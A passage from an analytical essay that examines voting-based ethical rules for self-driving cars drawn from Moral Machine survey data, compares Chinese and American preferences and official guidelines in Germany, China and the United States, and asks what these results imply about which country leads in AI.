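The third step averages the weights over all voters. In the fourth, the car uses these averages to score each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score.

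Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in their model. The outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support.

In 3,000 test cases, the summary model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes, and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how well the summary model reproduces that vote, not how well any of the models predicts what people want.

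That depends on the second step, for which there is little data. In a simulation with known preferences, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% with 100. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 each, fewer than the number of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite later work that reduces it by assuming voters' weights come from a common distribution. They also describe a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many of the few dozen participants made as many as 100 comparisons and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

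Another way to deal with the shortage is to pool each country's respondents into a single voter. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) does this to test voting rules, but warns that the results don't show such models are ready for real use.

Averaging weights also gives more influence to people who answer consistently. Suppose two voters each have a weight of 0.3 in favour of the young, so they spare the younger person 62% of the time. A third has a weight of −1.5 and spares the older person 93% of the time. The average weight is −0.3, so the car would always spare the older person, although two of the three voters favour the younger person. An AMCE also gives more influence to consistent respondents, so it can mislead in the same way.

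### What a Chinese and an American system would do

If a car always chooses the highest-scoring outcome, the size of the majority makes no difference. Chinese visitors spared the younger group in about 69% of scenes that involved a choice between younger and older people, and American visitors did so in about 77%, but a car built from either country's answers would spare the younger group every time. The weaker Chinese preference for the young would therefore not make elderly pedestrians any safer.

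The two systems could therefore disagree only when attributes conflict, as when a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. To estimate how each public would choose, we can convert the AMCEs into log-odds:

log-odds = ln[(1 + AMCE) / (1 − AMCE)]

This is the logarithm of the number of times respondents spared the favoured side for each time they spared the other. If we assume that attributes are additive, meaning that each one shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever else is in the scene, we can subtract the figure for age from the figure for number. The midpoints of the earlier estimates give:

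| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Age: AMCE | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Age: log-odds | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Number: AMCE | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Number: log-odds | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Number minus age | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Share sparing the two elderly people | 53% | 51% |
| Share, allowing for the range of the AMCE estimates | 48–58% | 45–57% |

Both publics appear almost evenly divided, and the estimates are too rough to show which way either majority leans. The countries differ by about 2 points, less than they do on age alone (8 points) or number alone (6 points). Chinese visitors have weaker preferences on both attributes, and in this case the two differences nearly cancel out.

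When two attributes conflict, the majority's choice depends on the ratio of their weights. If Chinese log-odds were exactly two thirds of American ones on every attribute, the two majorities would agree in every scene. The actual ratio of the weight on number to the weight on age is about 1.15 in China and 1.02 in the United States.

The calculation probably undervalues the child in both countries. The AMCE for number averages over scenes with one to four extra characters. Awad and colleagues found that it roughly matched the effect of two extra characters, so the effect of one is probably smaller. The AMCE for age includes scenes that set a boy against a man, so the preference for a child over an elderly person is probably stronger than that average. Correcting for both might show that most people in each country would spare the child.

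Additivity is also a strong assumption. If the same 70 people in 100 favour both the young and the larger group when nothing else differs, their answers don't show whether they would save a few young people or a larger number of old people. But each session included one random scene, for a total of about 3 million worldwide. Some of these must have posed that choice, so researchers could check the calculation against people's actual decisions.

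The two majorities are more likely to disagree when age conflicts with the law. Under the same assumption, most people would spare an old man crossing on green over a child crossing on red if their country's AMCE for lawfulness exceeded its AMCE for age, which is about 0.38 in China and about 0.54 in the United States. China ranks 9th for sparing people who cross legally and 115th for sparing the young, so a Chinese system might well save the old man where an American one would save the child. If so, the countries would disagree about both age and how much protection someone should lose for breaking a traffic law.

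### Why consult the public at all

Awad and colleagues argue that engineers and ethicists can't settle a self-driving car's ethical rules alone. People who reject the rules may refuse to buy the car or tolerate it on their roads, and the public would then lose any safety benefit. Noothigattu and colleagues add that ethicists have no agreed theory to program into the car, so a rule that society approves may be the best substitute. They would use voting only when the car can't avoid the dilemma by technical means and the law doesn't settle what to do.

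Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the Moral Machine results as "the final word" because the samples may not be representative, and they hope governments will organise public consultations. They accept that a government might reasonably refuse to give children special status, but say it would have to explain why. They expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child under such a policy.

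### Prejudice, morality and rare crashes

A machine built from public opinion may copy the public's prejudices. Moral Machine visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people and fit people over less fit ones. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper's suggestion that combining many people's views could cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. Averaging does this for mistakes in different directions, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share.

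Designers can remove status from the list of attributes, and Noothigattu and colleagues agree that it's debatable whether gender and profession should count. But then someone other than the voters makes one of the most important moral decisions, so a system can't get all of its ethics from a vote. This can still be democratic, since many constitutions protect some rights from majority vote.

Critics can also object that a survey shows what people prefer, not what is right. Thomson changed her mind about the bystander without a poll, and a poll wouldn't have shown that she was wrong. Defenders can reply that a regulator needs a rule people can live with, so public acceptance matters even if it proves nothing about morality.

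That reply has merit, but researchers who want to learn which rule people would accept should ask them about rules. When Bigman and Gray did so, most respondents wanted cars to ignore age. The Moral Machine instead asked what a car should do in individual crashes. Its data may therefore be a poor guide even for its authors' intended purpose of gauging acceptance.

Others doubt that cars need such rules. In *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, the philosopher Li Dashan of Shanghai University argues that a self-driving car should be an expert driver. He says it needs what he calls first-order algorithms, which cover things like traffic law, but that higher-order ones, such as a utilitarian rule for choosing victims, are neither necessary nor feasible and would make it a worse driver. Luo and Mei reply in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*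 that moral algorithms can reduce losses in accidents, clarify who is responsible and increase public trust. They want the government to impose one standard on the whole industry after wide discussion of what it should contain.

Awad and colleagues admit that nobody knows how often real dilemmas occur, but they think society should agree on an answer in advance even if such cases are extremely rare. They argue more convincingly that cars distribute risk all the time. A car that gives a cyclist more room when passing may move closer to a truck, so its software has to balance the danger to the cyclist against the danger to its passengers.

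This makes the ethics of driving an everyday matter but also makes the Moral Machine's answers less useful. Its scenes specify who everyone is and who will die. A visitor who saves a passenger over a cyclist hasn't told us whether to accept a one-in-a-million risk to the passenger to remove a two-in-a-million risk to the cyclist.

### Official rules in Germany, China and the United States

Germany produced the first official guidelines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of experts appointed by the transport minister, prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. In an interview for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge said that a car that must hit either a child or an older person shouldn't decide by personal characteristics at all, because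 human dignity is inviolable.

The commission did allow general programming to reduce the number of injuries, provided that it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so such programming is initially in everyone's interest, including those it eventually harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few who can't be identified beforehand. A rule that favoured the young would fail this test, because it would shift risk onto people who are already old.

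The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. Foot's runaway tram is close to such a case.

Germany's parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge explain in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) that cars able to drive themselves within a defined area must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The three scholars, one of whom sat on the commission, think the Act deals poorly with unavoidable accidents.

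China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for automated driving in July 2025. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) reports that they call for minimising harm to humans when an accident is unavoidable. The priority on protecting life covers people inside and outside the vehicle, according to *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025). Neither report mentions a rule about age. Gong Ke, a member of the national ethics subcommittee on AI, told Wang's newspaper that the guidelines also address algorithmic discrimination. That might cover a car that favoured the young, but he didn't give this example.

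American federal guidance has been less specific. In 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration listed ethical considerations among the topics for makers of automated vehicles to address, but it dropped them from the list in its 2017 guidance. Both documents were voluntary, and the agency did not tell manufacturers in either one how to weigh age or the number of lives.

None of these governments has simply adopted its public's answers:

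| | Official position on numbers | Official position on age | Most visitors' choice in the car scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | may reduce injuries in general, but may not sacrifice one person for others | no distinction allowed | the larger and younger groups |
| China | minimise harm to humans | none reported | the larger and younger groups |
| United States | none in the 2016 and 2017 guidance | none in the 2016 and 2017 guidance | the larger and younger groups |

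The German rules depart furthest from the survey answers. Visitors from every ranked country favoured the young, and 82% of German respondents would flip the switch in the trolley case, yet the commission rejected both choices. China's call to minimise harm fits the Chinese majority's preference for sparing the larger group, but majorities in every other ranked country shared that preference.

Anyone predicting the two countries' rules from their trolley answers would probably have got them the wrong way round. Only 58% of Chinese respondents would flip the switch, but the reported Chinese guidelines state fewer limits on harm reduction than the German code does. "Minimise harm" is vague, however, and Chinese officials may not intend it to permit killing a bystander. Germany's rules have more to do with its constitution than with its trolley answers. The commission relied on a 2006 judgment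 in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims.

### From crash choices to a future led by either country

Using these results to judge whether it matters which country leads in AI assumes that the public's answers shape the goals of those who control AI, that those goals shape the systems, and that the systems act accordingly. Under those assumptions, the fact that Chinese and American visitors mostly want the same outcomes in a crash might suggest that it matters little which country leads, while the gap in the trolley cases might suggest the opposite.

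Even if each of these links were fairly strong, the whole chain would be weak. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.5 and nothing else connected the public's answers to the systems' behaviour. The overall correlation would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the public's answers would account for less than 2% of the variation in what the systems did. The 0.5 is invented, and some of the real links may be weaker. Models don't reliably answer like their own country's public, and even people's answers to dilemmas are a poor guide to how they act.

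The dilemmas also leave out most of what people worry about in an AI future. The man in blue makes one choice, gains nothing from it and has no power over anyone afterwards. A government or company with highly capable AI might be able to keep its power indefinitely, so it would matter greatly whether anyone could vote it out, take it to court or criticise it safely. We can learn almost nothing about these checks on power from a public's willingness to flip a switch. For example, Vietnamese and American visitors gave similar answers about crashes, but their countries have very different rules about political opposition.

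Even for cars, choosing victims is a small part of the ethics. Only a few of the German commission's 20 rules deal with unavoidable accidents. Others cover who is liable, who controls the data and whether the state may force people to give up driving. The commission also called central control of all traffic ethically questionable if it can't safely rule out total surveillance of road users. People who agreed on every Moral Machine scene could still disagree about whether to allow such control.

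The dilemmas also leave out the distribution of wealth, risk and future generations. If AI produces enormous wealth, someone has to decide how much goes to the owners of the technology, to other citizens and to people abroad. Developers must decide whether to release a system that would probably save many lives but has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The dilemmas involve no such gamble, because every death in them is certain. Almost all of the potential victims are already alive, so the answers don't show how much respondents would give up for people born a century from now.

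The best argument for taking the dilemmas seriously anyway is that they test some basic values, and either public could have failed. If most Chinese or American visitors had spared the smaller group, or had almost always saved executives at the expense of homeless people, we would have good reason to worry about machines that reflected their views. An AI system that allocates ambulances or vaccines needs to get these values right under any government. The results are good evidence against the idea that either public places little value on human life or doesn't care how many people die.

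The Moral Machine results are much weaker evidence about which country should lead in AI. Visitors from every ranked country favoured the larger group, so a preference for saving more people doesn't set either China or the United States apart. The main arguments against either country leading also don't depend on whom its public would save in a crash. People who fear Chinese leadership usually point to censorship and one-party rule, and people who fear American leadership often point to the power of a few companies.
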